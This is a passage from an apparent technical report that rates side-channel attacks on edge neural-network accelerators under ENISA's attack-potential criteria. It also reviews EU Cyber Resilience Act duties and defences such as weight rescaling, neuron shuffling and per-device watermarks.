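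Evaluators can give the attack more points if it needs special samples, such as units with their protections turned off. They also have to consider similar products with weaker protections, because an attacker who can buy one may not need the maker's samples.

Evaluators score each attack twice. The identification score covers working out the attack and showing it succeeds. The exploitation score covers repeating it on another unit, assuming a different attacker follows written instructions. Publishing a method can therefore make the next attack much easier, even if the first one took experts months.

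The sum of the two scores determines the product's rating. A product with a total of 15 or less gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means it resists attackers with "Basic" potential, 21 to 24 "Enhanced-Basic", 25 to 30 "Moderate", and 31 or more "High".

### Rating the Edge TPU attack

The table applies these criteria to the attack by Kurian and colleagues on MobileNet V1, a 28-layer network. It is only an illustration, because the criteria were written for smart cards and the Edge TPU is a general-purpose accelerator.

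| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a month to set up and test | 3 | Less than a week, at three hours per layer | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert, to carry out a newly published attack | 5 | Proficient, to follow instructions | 2 |
| Knowledge | Public information | 0 | Public information | 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 units | 0 | Fewer than 10 units | 0 |
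| Equipment | Probe station and high-end oscilloscope | 3 | The same | 4 |
| Special samples | None, as development boards are on general sale | 0 | Not counted | – |
| Total | | 11 | | 10 |

The total is 21, so the chip would just reach "Enhanced-Basic". The set-up time is an estimate, but allowing more than a month for set-up would raise the total only to 23, which is in the same band. Attacking the deepest network in the study, which had 242 layers, would take about 30 days. If exploitation took more than a month, the total would rise from 21 to 25, or "Moderate", although the chip would be no better protected.

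For comparison, Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker uses correlation analysis to extract an encryption key from a secure chip. The attack scores 26 points, including 6 because the attacker needs closely guarded design information. Kurian and colleagues worked without inside knowledge of the Edge TPU.

The Edge TPU's score could be much lower if every camera in a product line ran the same network. Under ENISA's rules, exploitation normally earns no points when the identification phase has already revealed a master key that all units share. A shared architecture is similar, because an attacker who has recovered it once can pass it on. Only the 11 identification points would then remain, which is too few for any rating.

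User data is different, because the attacker has to measure each victim's device. With the same assumptions about preparation, the Raspberry Pi attack would earn 11 points for identification. Recording the victim's device would add 2 points for expertise, 4 for equipment and none for time if it took less than an hour. The total, 17, would put the board in the "Basic" band. But an evaluator could not yet justify that score, because the attack has to work on another unit and the researchers tested only one collection of traces.

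The smart-card criteria also assume that the attacker has obtained the device and can study it with no time limit. This assumption fits someone extracting weights at home, but not a visitor who has ten minutes beside a medical instrument. A companion document, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to hardware devices with security boxes* (2025), includes a separate factor called "window of opportunity". An evaluator assessing leaks of user data would need a similar factor.

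### What law and certification require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including many edge devices. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026.

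The European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act* require "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and tie the more specific duties to the manufacturer's risk assessment. The Act does not set a minimum number of traces or a score that a product must reach. *Annex I — Essential cybersecurity requirements*, a summary of the specific duties, lists protecting the confidentiality of data that a product stores, transmits or processes, and processing only the data that the product needs for its function. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) quotes further duties to limit attack surfaces, "including external interfaces", and to reduce the impact of incidents.

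None of these requirements mentions side channels, but a prompt or medical scan is data that the product processes, even if it never leaves the chip. A company that sells a diagnostic device for use in public places therefore has good reason to include nearby attackers in its risk assessment. The company might reasonably decide that a sensor with a public model and no personal data needs no protection against them. The reporting duties are unlikely to reveal many thefts by passive recording, because a manufacturer cannot report an attack it has not detected.

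To certify smart cards and similar devices, ENISA requires evaluators to consider a list of attacks that includes side channels, induced faults and physical changes to the chip, though they do not have to carry out every one. ENISA estimates that testing a new chip at the most demanding level takes one person about three months, which would be hard to justify for many cheap sensors.

The February 2025 version of ENISA's criteria was marked as not yet legally binding. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and software, shows the same score bands in slides from May 2026. PSA Certified (2025), a certification scheme for connected devices, also rates attacks by time, expertise and knowledge.

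Buyers need to check which parts of a product a certificate covers. A camera may contain a certified chip that protects its encryption keys, yet run its neural network on an accelerator that nobody has evaluated. The certificate would not show whether the accelerator leaks the network's weights or the camera's pictures.

### Limiting what one device can reveal

In their November 2026 survey, Oesch and colleagues advise designers to replace general claims of security with explanations of what an attacker can obtain from one device, how that would help them attack others, and how the owner can detect unauthorised changes and recover from them.

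They also want every security claim to state the attacker's budget. For example, a camera maker might claim that someone with one captured camera, €50,000 of equipment and a million traces of chosen inputs cannot recover any first-layer weights. A laboratory could test that claim, and a buyer could judge whether a likely attacker has a bigger budget. Oesch and colleagues add that the test should use an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. They also ask researchers to report how closely a stolen model matches the original and how much the defence costs.

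One of the methods they discuss changes a network's weights without changing its answers. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by a weight w and applies ReLU, and the next layer multiplies the result by v. For any positive number d,

(v / d) × ReLU(d × w × x) = v × ReLU(w × x)

If w is 3, v is 6 and x is 4, the answer is 72. With d = 3, the device stores weights of 9 and 2 instead, and the answer is still 72. The device can also reorder the neurons in a layer, as long as it rearranges the next layer's weights to match. If it picks new values and a new order each time it starts, an attacker cannot simply combine traces from before and after a restart.

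A camera that analyses 30 frames a second and restarts once a day would still produce about 2.6 million traces between restarts, more than some attacks on Jetson boards needed. Changing the weights for every inference would solve this but take more computation and storage. Setting d = 2 would do little to disguise the signal of a product, because doubling a whole number leaves its count of one-bits unchanged. Rounding can also change the answers when a network uses 8-bit weights, and the method does not work with every activation function. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method adds anything to shuffling and masking.

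A company can put a different hidden mark in each device's model so that, after a theft, it can trace a leaked copy to the device it came from. The mark may help the company prove ownership, but it cannot stop a thief from using the model in private. Owners can also send devices test inputs with known answers to check whether someone has altered the model. These tests would not detect an attacker who only records emissions, because recording them doesn't change the model.

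The easiest protection may be to keep a secret off the device. A company could run its most valuable model on a guarded server and a smaller one on the camera, although users would then have to trust the server with some of their data. A designer can also limit how much of the earlier conversation a language model processes before each answer. The hidden state depends on all of that text, so with a long history, one recording could give an attacker a chance to learn about much more than the latest question.
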